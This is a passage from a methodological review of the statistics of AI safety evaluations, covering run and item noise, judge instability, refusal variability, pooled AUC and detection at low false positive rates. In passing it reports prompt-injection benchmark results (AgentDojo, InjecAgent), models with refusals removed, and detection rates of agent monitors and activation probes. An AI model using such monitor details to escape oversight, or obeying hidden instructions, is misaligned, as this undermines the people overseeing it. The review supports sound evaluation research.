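where $r$ is the correlation between the two models' pass rates on individual problems. At $r$ = 0.5 this is 0.196, twice the run part. At $r$ = 0.9 it is 0.039, less than half. The two are equal at about 0.76. Zhou and colleagues also report that GPT-4.1, which led by 0.6 points, came out ahead in 57% of their bootstrap samples. Working backwards from that figure gives a correlation of roughly 0.8, with a wide margin of error. The same data in which item noise clearly dominates each model's score are therefore compatible with about equal amounts of both in the gap.

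Temperature accounts for some of the rest. On CRUXEval, which tests whether models can predict what a program does, Wang found more run noise than item noise at a temperature of 0.8 and the reverse at 0.2, with about the same total noise at both. Zhou and colleagues used 0.3, which is near the lower setting. The task also matters, because a benchmark with many problems of medium difficulty has more run noise than one on which models nearly always pass or nearly always fail.

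The variance between items' five-run averages overstates the item part because it still includes a fifth of the run part, and adding items does not remove this error. With five answers per question on MATH500, Wang found that ignoring it gave errors of about 70% in the item part of the gap, even with 2,000 resampled questions. Subtracting the run noise, as in the procedure for AUC above, corrects the error.

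Wang tested only right-or-wrong scores and says that his findings may not extend to other measures. For AUC on safety prompts, whether item noise or run noise is larger probably depends on how the model produces its scores. The probability of a "flag" token read directly after the prompt barely changes between runs, so item noise should dominate even in a paired comparison. Run noise could be much larger if the model samples a chain of reasoning before rating the prompt. An evaluator can measure run noise by repeating the evaluation two or three times.

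### Ten re-runs of a leaderboard

Some leaderboards rank models by win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge, itself a language model, prefers the model's answer to a reference model's. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) tested how repeatable such rankings are. It collected answers from ten models once, then had each of four judges assess them ten times at temperature zero.

When Gemini 2.5 Pro was the judge, two runs gave different verdicts on about 5% of comparisons. Its top one, top three and top five nevertheless contained the same models in all ten runs, because the changes mostly cancelled out over 500 or 805 prompts. The results on Arena-Hard, the benchmark with 500 prompts, differed a good deal between judges:

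| Judge | Verdicts that differ between two runs | Top three changes | Top five changes | Unresolved neighbours: prompts only | Unresolved neighbours: judge runs only | Unresolved neighbours: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.9% | 0% | 0% | 6 of 9 | 3 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.1% | 0% | 36–56% | 7 of 9 | 3 of 9 | 7 of 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.2% | 51–62% | 38% | 5 of 9 | 4 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
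| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.6% | 0% | 53% | 7 of 9 | 4 of 9 | 7 of 9 |

The top-three and top-five columns give the share of pairs of runs in which the set of models differed, shown as a range where exact ties made the set ambiguous. Claude Haiku 4.5 hardly ever changed a verdict, yet its top five often changed because two models were nearly tied for fifth place. A low rate of changed verdicts does not guarantee a stable ranking when the gap between models is small enough.

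The formula at the start of this section predicts one of these reversals quite well. On AlpacaEval 2, which has 805 prompts, Llama 4 Maverick had a win rate of 0.396 and Llama 3.3 70B had 0.393. If a model wins a comparison with probability $p$, two runs disagree with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is twice the run variance for that prompt. Gemini's disagreement rate of 5.3% on this benchmark therefore implies a standard deviation of about 0.0057 in each model's win rate. If the true gap is 0.003, the lower model should lead in about 36% of runs, and it led in four of the ten.

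The last three columns of the table count the gaps between neighbours that Ayyagari could not resolve in a bootstrap, first resampling only the prompts, then only the judge's runs, then both. Adding the judge's noise to the noise from the choice of prompts made at most one more gap unresolved. The choice of prompts is the larger source of noise even though the comparison is paired. This fits the explanation above, because the models' answers were fixed and the only run noise came from the judge. Generating new answers in each run would have added more run noise. Ayyagari also did not disable caching, which could have returned stored verdicts and made some judges look steadier than they are.

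### Refusals that change between runs

Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, repeated a safety evaluation directly. He gave 876 harmful requests to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures. A judge model labelled each of the 70,080 responses as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Over the 20 settings, between 18% and 28% of the requests received more than one label, depending on the model. Part of that comes from changing the temperature, which is not strictly a repetition. The figures for each temperature separately vary only the seed:

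| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 9.2% | 12.0% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 15.4% | 17.6% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 20.1% | 18.6% |
| 1.0 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 22.8% | 18.4% |

Some of these changes come from the judge. Qwen 2.5 gave five identical responses to 154 of the requests at temperature zero, but the judge labelled nine of those sets inconsistently. The three-way scale also increases the number of unstable requests. Their average share over all 20 settings fell from 24.9% to 11.4% when partial compliance was counted as refusal, and to 17.8% when it was counted as compliance.

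A model's overall score can be stable even when its answers to individual requests are not. Suppose that each of the 23.6% of requests on which Llama's label changed at temperature 1.0 had an independent 50% chance of refusal in every run, and that the other labels never changed. The refusal rate over 876 requests would then have a standard deviation of only 0.8 percentage points between runs. That is enough to reorder two models with nearly equal refusal rates, but not two that differ by five points. The instability matters more for whether a model will ever comply with a particular request, since a user can ask again.

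Larsen also reports that a single response from Llama matched the majority label over all 20 settings 92.5% of the time, and the majority of ten responses matched it 97.8% of the time. These figures are somewhat too high because the majority of 20 includes the responses being checked, so agreement must reach 100% when all 20 are used, however unstable the model is.

### SimpleAudit, where each run is an item

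SimpleAudit is a tool for comparing the safety of language models when no labelled benchmark exists, for example for public services in Norwegian. One language model, the auditor, questions the model under test over several turns, and another, the judge, grades the conversation from 0 to 4. The model's score is its average grade over a set of scenarios, rescaled to 0 to 100, and a higher score means safer behaviour.

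To validate the tool, Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026), in *When No Benchmark Exists*, used models whose safety they had reason to rank in advance. They took three sizes of Qwen3.5 and compared each with an altered version from which somebody had removed the tendency to refuse. Every version went through the same eight Norwegian scenarios ten times. They then calculated how well the scores separated the ten runs of the original from the ten runs of the altered version:

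| Judge | Auditor | AUC for 4B model (95% interval) | AUC for 9B model (95% interval) | AUC for 35B model (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35B | 35B | 0.970 (0.90–1.00) | 0.995 (0.97–1.00) | 1.000 (1.00–1.00) |
| 35B | 122B | 0.890 (0.71–1.00) | 0.905 (0.76–1.00) | 0.995 (0.97–1.00) |
| 122B | 35B | 0.955 (0.86–1.00) | 1.000 (1.00–1.00) | 1.000 (1.00–1.00) |
| 122B | 122B | 1.000 (1.00–1.00) | 0.980 (0.92–1.00) | 1.000 (1.00–1.00) |

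These AUCs compare runs instead of items, so ten runs of each version make 100 pairs. The AUC in the bottom row is 0.980 because one low-scoring run of the original model put two of the 100 pairs in the wrong order.

An AUC over runs is the probability that a single run of each model puts the two models in the right order. In the example at the start of this section, that probability was 64%, so the AUC would be 0.64. The AUCs in the table mean that between 0% and 11% of single-run comparisons put the models in the wrong order. This is good evidence that SimpleAudit detects the removal of refusals, but little evidence about whether it could separate two ordinary models, which differ much less.

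These values are also not comparable with AUCs over prompts. Reducing run noise, for example by averaging over more scenarios, pushes an AUC over runs towards 1 even if the gap between the models stays the same. The intervals come from resampling runs, so they leave out the uncertainty from the choice of these eight scenarios. Five of the intervals run from 1.00 to 1.00, as bootstrap intervals always do when the separation is perfect.

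Gautam and colleagues also examined how many runs are needed for a stable score. They drew subsets of the ten runs and measured how far each scenario's score was from its ten-run average. For the original models, the average difference fell from 8.3 points with one run to 0.9 with nine, and they concluded that scores are stable to within about one point after ten runs.

The fall to 0.9 is mostly an artefact of the method. If the subsets are drawn without replacement, leaving out a run with score $x$ changes the ten-run average $m$ to

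$$\frac{10m - x}{9} = m + \frac{m-x}{9}$$

so the nine-run average is always exactly one ninth as far from $m$ as the omitted run was. One ninth of 8.3 is 0.92. The figure for nine runs therefore adds nothing to the figure for one run, and the distance at ten runs would be zero for any tool, however noisy.

A fairer test would compare the first set of ten runs with a second, independent set. If the noise is roughly normal, an average distance of 8.3 points implies a standard deviation of about 11 points between runs. Two ten-run averages for the same scenario would then differ by about 4 points on average, rather than 0.9.

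Scores over a whole set of scenarios vary less between runs. Gautam and colleagues also ran two model families, Borealis and Gemma 3, ten times on a larger set of 36 scenarios. The 12B and 27B versions of Borealis scored 42.3 and 43.7, with standard deviations between runs of 4.4 and 5.0 points, so each ten-run average has a standard error of about 1.5 points. If the true gap is the observed 1.4 points, one run of each would give the wrong order 42% of the time, and ten runs of each would do so 25% of the time. Gautam and colleagues rightly do not claim that the larger version is safer. At 27B, Borealis scored 6.0 points higher than Gemma 3. If both have a standard deviation of 5 points, ten runs of each would give the wrong order less than 1% of the time. Their conclusion that ten runs are enough for gaps of 5 to 20 points is therefore reasonable for these 36 scenarios, although the stability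 curve does not support it.

### When a run includes training

When the evaluator trains the guard model or probe, repeating the evaluation can also mean training it again. Reimers and Gurevych showed early on how much this matters in *Why Comparing Single Performance Scores Does Not Allow to Draw Conclusions* (2018). They trained 100,000 neural networks on each of seven text-labelling tasks, changing only the random seed. They then compared the networks in pairs by F1, which combines precision and recall at one threshold, using a bootstrap test on the test items. Although both networks in every pair came from the same method, between 11% and 34% of the differences were significant at the 0.05 level. Choosing the best of 50 networks on separate development data before each comparison only lowered the range to between 9% and 29%.

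The test was valid, since two networks trained with different seeds can differ in quality and a test on the items can detect that. But it doesn't show that one training method is better than the other, because it leaves out the luck of training. A t-test on runs has the opposite problem when the claim is about new items, because it leaves out item noise. The luck of training doesn't matter to someone choosing between two finished guard models, since the chosen model will stay as it is. Recommending a way to train guard models, however, requires training each kind several times. *Auditing the Judge* reports a spread of up to 0.014, which suggests that for AUC the effect can be larger than many published gaps.

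## Experiments that change the setup: data mix, judge, benchmark and measure

A significance test compares two models under one setup, which includes the items, the wording of the instructions, the source of the labels and the measure. The true gap may be larger, smaller or reversed under another setup, and the p-value gives no information about that. In the running example, a different wording of the instructions could shift the gap between models A and B in all five runs. A t-test on runs cannot detect this shift, just as it cannot detect item noise, however many runs the evaluator adds.

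The evaluator has to try other setups to find out whether a ranking holds under them. Each setup could count as one observation in a sign test, but the test would need at least six setups to reach significance, and they would have to be a fair sample of those people might reasonably use. Researchers rarely have such a sample, so most studies of this kind describe how far the results move without running a significance test.

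### Data mix

Evaluators often pool items from several datasets and compute one AUC. The pooled AUC counts every pair of a harmful and a harmless item, including pairs whose items come from different datasets. Sudjianto and Liu (2025), in *Decomposing Global AUC into Cluster-Level Contributions for Localized Model Diagnostics*, write it as a weighted sum:

$$\mathrm{AUC} = \sum_i \sum_j w_{ij}\,\mathrm{AUC}_{ij}, \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{n_{+,i}\;n_{-,j}}{n_{+}\,n_{-}}$$

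Here $\mathrm{AUC}_{ij}$ is the probability that a random positive item from dataset $i$ scores higher than a random negative item from dataset $j$. If five datasets have the same size and the same share of harmful items, a fifth of all positive-negative pairs have both items from the same dataset.

Suppose an evaluator pools equal numbers of chat prompts and agent transcripts, and half of each are harmful. One model separates harmful from harmless items perfectly within each dataset, but scores every transcript above every chat prompt. Another model scores the harmful item above the harmless one in 80% of pairs, whichever datasets the two items come from.

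| Harmful item | Harmless item | Share of all pairs | Right order, first model | Right order, second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Chat | 25% | 100% | 80% |
| Transcript | Transcript | 25% | 100% | 80% |
| Transcript | Chat | 25% | 100% | 80% |
| Chat | Transcript | 25% | 0% | 80% |
| **Pooled AUC** | | | **0.75** | **0.80** |

The first model's AUC is 0.20 higher on each dataset and 0.05 lower on the pooled items. With enough items, DeLong's test would show it to be significantly better on each dataset and significantly worse on the pool, and all three results would be correct.

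The order of the models also depends on the proportions of the data mix. If chat prompts make up a share $q$ of the items, the first model's pooled AUC is $\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\left[q^2 + (1-q)^2\right]$. This is 0.84 with an 80:20 mix and 0.76 with a 60:40 mix, so the two models swap places even though every item keeps the same score. The problem grows with the number of datasets, and a model that is perfect within each of ten equal datasets has a pooled AUC of only 0.55 if its scores for each dataset fall in a separate band.

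Pooling datasets can also inflate a model's AUC. Suppose two datasets are the same size, and 90% of the items are harmful in one and 10% in the other. A model that only recognises which dataset an item comes from, and gives higher scores to items from the mostly harmful one, has an AUC of 0.5 within each dataset but 0.90 on the pooled data. If all the harmful prompts come from one source and all the harmless ones from another, an evaluator cannot distinguish this model from a perfect one.

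Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi (2026), in *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?*, looked for such reversals in real scores. They re-analysed 11,019 published answers by one language model, Stable LM 2 12B, to four sets of questions: general knowledge, reading comprehension, school mathematics and trivia. Each answer came with uncertainty scores from 35 methods, which gives 595 pairs of methods to compare. An uncertainty score should be higher when the answer is wrong. Movahhedrad and colleagues split the answers into two halves, one for finding reversals and one for confirming them, and kept questions about the same story in the same half.

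On the confirmation half, one method beat the other within all four tasks in 239 of the 595 pairs. In 66 of those pairs, the winner had the lower pooled AUC under some mix of the tasks. For example, a score based on the probability of the whole answer beat a score based on contradictions between repeated answers in every task. Its pooled AUC was 0.080 higher when the four tasks had equal weight, but 0.079 lower on an even mix of mathematics and trivia. Turning its lead into a deficit of 0.01 required shifting about 17% of the total weight between tasks.

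The 66 reversals came from differences in scale between tasks, as in the invented example. When Movahhedrad and colleagues replaced each method's scores with approximate ranks within each task, all 66 disappeared, while every within-task AUC stayed the same. But if answers to one kind of question really are wrong more often, the original scores may reflect that, and ranking within tasks discards this information. Even with these ranks, 347 of the 595 pairs still changed order under some mix, mostly because different methods were better at different tasks.

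The count of 66 is a kind of upper limit, since it includes any mix that reverses the order, however unlikely in practice. In the first half of the data, 62 pairs showed such a reversal, and 55 of them also reversed in the second half at the same mixes. The count also depends on the labels, as only 13 pairs reversed in the second half under all three rules tried for marking answers as correct. In a second study, on detecting an image classifier's mistakes, 15 of 18 comparisons had the same winner in all four families of image distortion, and no mix of the families reversed any of the 15. Those scores all came from the outputs of one classifier, which probably made their scales more alike.

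When the items being classified are a model's own answers, the data mix can change even if the questions stay the same. In *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits*, Cieślak and Łubiński (2026) studied a checker that scored whether answers to school mathematics problems had the required format. After further training of the model that wrote the answers, the share of failures that had the right format rose from 16% to 96%. The checker's AUC for separating fully successful answers from all failures fell from 0.92 to 0.51, although it still separated successes from format failures almost perfectly (AUC 0.995).

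The AUC of a flawless format checker would have fallen from 0.92 to 0.52, because the checker gives all well-formatted answers the same score. In another task, a flawless checker had a lower AUC of this kind (0.515) than an imperfect one (0.532), whose scores happened to carry some information about the other failures. Testing a safety monitor on successive versions of a model raises the same difficulty, because a fall in AUC may mean either that the monitor has become worse or that the newer model fails in ways the monitor was never meant to detect.

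### Pooled AUC or an average over datasets

The average of the per-dataset AUCs leaves out pairs whose two examples come from different datasets. In the invented example, this average is 1.00 for the first model and 0.80 for the second. Movahhedrad and colleagues consider it appropriate when people use the rankings only within each task, as an operator does when setting one threshold for chat prompts and another for agent transcripts. If one threshold has to serve all traffic, the pooled AUC is more relevant, provided the data mix resembles that traffic. The evaluator can calculate each $\mathrm{AUC}_{ij}$ once and recombine them with different weights, without running the models again.

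Papers also differ in how they average AUCs. *LPDS* (2026), which studies how reliably models solve variations of the same problem, calculates an AUC within each group of variations and weights it by the number of pairs. Under this rule, a dataset with ten times as many items in each class counts a hundred times as much. With equal weights, a tiny dataset with a noisy AUC counts as much as a large one.

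The sign test and the signed-rank test across datasets use per-dataset AUCs, so they also ignore cross-dataset pairs. A model could beat another on all 20 datasets in a sign test and still be the worse choice for a filter that uses a single threshold.

### Judges and configurations

*How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026) changed only the instructions to the judge model, which decides whether a response is harmful. Six models each answered the 400 harmful requests in HarmBench once, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the answers under 12 prompts. Each prompt asked for either a claim-by-claim check or an overall verdict, with or without casting the judge as an expert. Zhang wrote three wordings of each of the four combinations and used the same definition of harm in all of them.

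DeepSeek V3's measured rate of harmful responses ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% across the 12 prompts. Rewording one combination moved the rate by 20 points. Most of the variation came from requests involving copyright, where the rate varied by about 40 points, compared with at most 5.4 points in any other category. Whether a paraphrase of a protected text counts as harmful is open to interpretation, so a small change in wording can change the judgment.

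To compare the resulting rankings, Zhang used *Kendall's τ*. For two rankings of $n$ models without ties,

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

where $C$ is the number of pairs of models that both rankings place in the same order and $D$ is the number they place in opposite orders. Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings give 0 on average. The mean over all pairs of prompts was 0.89. Six models make 15 pairs, so two prompts typically disagreed about slightly less than one pair.

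The disagreements were mostly in the middle of the ranking. DeepSeek V3 had the highest harmful rate under every prompt. GLM-5 had a higher rate than Claude Sonnet 4.6 under nine of the 12 prompts, a lower rate under two and the same rate under one. When Zhang resampled the requests, the order of these two models differed between prompts in 84% of the samples. That figure overstates the effect of wording, because two models with such similar rates will often switch order under at least one of 12 prompts by chance, depending on which requests are sampled. MiniMax M2's order relative to GPT-4.1 changed in about half of the samples, although Zhang calls its position as the safest model stable.

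With three judge models instead of one, the mean τ fell to 0.74. Each judge used different prompts, so this comparison can't separate the effect of the judge from the effect of the prompt wording. The study covers one benchmark and one response per request, and has no human labels to show which prompt is most accurate.

In *SafetyRepro*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) compared Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Yi-1.5-9B, all compressed to run on consumer hardware, on five benchmarks of truthfulness, bias, hate speech and excessive refusal. They varied the prompt template, the amount of randomness, the number of worked examples and the scoring method. Four of the benchmarks had 48 configurations each, while CrowS-Pairs allowed only 12. For each pair of models, they calculated the share of configurations that reversed the majority order. The table gives the highest share among the three pairs, which cannot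 exceed 50%.

| Benchmark | All configurations | Written answers only | Answer probabilities only | Orders of the three models found, out of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 48% | 36% | 0% | 5 |
| BBQ | 44% | 25% | 8% | 4 |
| ToxiGen | 35% | 36% | 42% | 5 |
| XSTest | 29% | 36% | 17% | 6 |
| CrowS-Pairs | 25% | – | 25% | 3 |

On XSTest, which measures excessive refusal, an evaluator could obtain any of the six possible orders of the three models by choosing the configuration. One of the six appeared only at the higher of the two sampling temperatures. On TruthfulQA, the order was the same in all 12 configurations that compared the probabilities of the possible answers. Much of the instability on TruthfulQA therefore came from generating text and from switching between scoring methods.

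These percentages don't estimate how often published rankings are wrong, because the researchers chose the configurations by hand and counted a reversal by a single item the same as one by ten points. With about 295 items per benchmark and three models of similar size, many gaps were probably small. But the choice of software can make a large difference. When the same researchers ran one model through three widely used evaluation packages with nominally the same settings, its scores spanned about 22 points on TruthfulQA and 23 on BBQ, because the packages treat different things as the model's answer.

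### Benchmarks

Switching benchmarks changes both the prompts and the judge. Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, separated the two by collecting responses to the prompts of five benchmarks and scoring the same responses with all five benchmarks' methods. They tested 13 open models, including fine-tuned versions and versions altered to remove refusals.

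For the median model, unsafe rates had a standard deviation of 0.155 when the scoring method changed, compared with 0.099 when the prompts changed. Changing the scoring method produced the larger standard deviation for only eight of the 13 models, and Khan and Hadfield-Menell call the difference suggestive (one-sided p = 0.05). Several of the models are variants of the same originals, so the evidence is weaker than it would be from 13 independent models.

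One scoring method flagged about 97% of responses to its own prompts, so Khan and Hadfield-Menell left it out of the rankings. Under the other methods, Gemma 2 was always among the three safest models, and two of the altered models were always among the four least safe. The rank of a model fine-tuned on financial text varied across nine positions. Agreement between benchmarks also depended on the kind of harm, with an average rank correlation of 0.84 for fraud and 0.29 for privacy.

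Agent benchmarks agree even less. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, ran twelve models on four of them. AgentHarm tests whether an agent carries out harmful tasks. AgentDojo and InjecAgent test whether it obeys malicious instructions hidden in the data it reads, and ODCV-Bench tests whether it breaks rules to meet a target. They measured agreement with *Kendall's W*:

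$$W = \frac{12\,S}{m^2(n^3-n)}$$

where $m$ is the number of rankings, $n$ is the number of models, and $S$ is the sum of squared deviations of the models' rank totals from their mean. Identical rankings give 1, and random rankings average $1/m$, or 0.25 with four benchmarks. Multiplying $W$ by $m(n-1)$ gives the Friedman statistic, so the same test applies. Li, Fung and colleagues report $W$ = 0.10 and $p$ = 0.94 for the 11 models with complete results.

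InjecAgent contributes almost nothing to this figure, because 10 of the 11 models scored zero on it. If tied models share their average rank, the published scores give a $W$ of about 0.19, with or without InjecAgent. That is still no higher than random rankings would give. However, there are only four benchmarks, and many of the AgentHarm scores are too close to distinguish with samples of 50 tasks.

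Some reversals, however, are far too large to be noise. Grok 4.20 carried out 74% of the harmful tasks on AgentHarm and Claude Opus 4.6 carried out 6%. On AgentDojo, hidden instructions succeeded against Grok in 40% of cases and against Claude in every case. A model can be good at refusing users' harmful requests and bad at resisting hidden instructions, so these benchmarks need not agree. The gap between AgentDojo and InjecAgent is more surprising, since both test hidden instructions. Three models, including Claude, failed every AgentDojo case and no InjecAgent case.

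### What carries over to AUC

These four studies of judges, configurations and benchmarks ranked models by rates of unsafe responses or similar scores, not by AUC. Those scores depend on the threshold that the judge or the model applies. Using AUC would remove part of the instability, because AUC does not change when a new wording raises all of a model's scores without reordering them.

Two effects do carry over. A new prompt template can reorder a model's scores, and a new judge can change which items count as positive. Random labelling errors are the less serious case. If a share $\alpha$ of the items labelled harmful are really harmless, a share $\beta$ of those labelled harmless are really harmful, and the errors have nothing to do with the scores, then

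$$\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{measured}} = 0.5 + (1-\alpha-\beta)(\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{true}} - 0.5)$$

If 10% of the labels in each class are wrong at random, true AUCs of 0.95 and 0.92 become 0.86 and 0.836. The gap shrinks by a fifth, but the ranking stays the same. Label errors can reverse the ranking if they favour one model, for example because the judge makes the same mistakes as that model.

Movahhedrad and colleagues observed such a reversal. In one of their comparisons, the first method trailed by 0.12 when an answer to a reading question counted as correct only if it matched the reference text exactly. It led by 0.22 when the same answers were judged by a more lenient rule, which changed about a third of the reading comprehension labels.

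### AUC or detection at a low false positive rate

Even with fixed items and labels, the ranking can depend on the measure. Suppose a service receives a million prompts a day, of which 1,000 are harmful. A filter with a false positive rate of 1% raises about 10,000 false alarms a day, ten for every harmful prompt it could catch. Only the part of the ROC curve to the left of 1% matters to this service, and that part contributes at most 0.01 to the area. A model could catch no harmful prompts in that range and still have an AUC of 0.99. Reporting the true positive rate at a fixed, low false positive rate avoids this problem.

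*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) reports both AUC and the detection rate at a 1% false positive rate for probes that detect high-stakes conversations, with 500 test items in each class. Two of the probes had similar AUCs, 0.968 and 0.962, but detected 68% and 40% of the high-stakes items at that false positive rate. On a second set, of real conversations, the probes' ranking depended on the measure. The probe with the best AUC, 0.774, detected 5.1% of the high-stakes items at the same false positive rate, while one with an AUC of 0.755 detected 7.3%.

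The choice of false positive rate can matter as much. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) describes a monitor for language model agents with an AUC of 0.957. It detected 64% of the targeted cases at a 5% false positive limit and 74% at a 10% limit, short of the 80% the study had required in advance. Adding information from the model's internal activations had raised detection by 26 points at the 5% limit, with a 95% interval from 15 to 43. At the 10% limit the gain was 8 points, and the interval included zero.

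Detection at a low false positive rate is harder to measure precisely than AUC. With 500 harmless items, the 1% threshold depends on which five score highest, and with fewer than 100 harmless items it does not exist, so Bajwa and Poesio leave out the figure for such sets. The approximate variance of the detection rate $s$ at a false positive rate $f$ is

$$\mathrm{Var}(s) \approx \frac{s(1-s)}{n_{+}} + b^2\,\frac{f(1-f)}{n_{-}}$$

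where $b$ is the slope of the ROC curve at that point. Suppose that $s$ is 0.68, that $b$ is 10, and that there are 500 items per class. The standard error is then about 4.9 percentage points, most of it from the harmless items. DeLong's test does not apply to this measure. A paired bootstrap does, if the evaluator resets each model's threshold in every resample.

AUC is better when nobody has chosen a threshold. Sudjianto and Liu recommend it when users will pick the threshold later or need different thresholds in different contexts, and when the scores are used only to prioritize cases for human review. Bajwa and Poesio chose it as their main measure because their probes' scores are on different scales, so no single threshold would be comparable across probes or datasets. AUC also uses every item, so it is more practical for small test sets.

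AUC can be reported alongside other measures. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) reviews 32 measures and lists AUC as essential, along with a check of whether the predicted probabilities are accurate and a measure of practical benefit. An evaluator who also reports a detection rate should choose the false positive rate before seeing the results.
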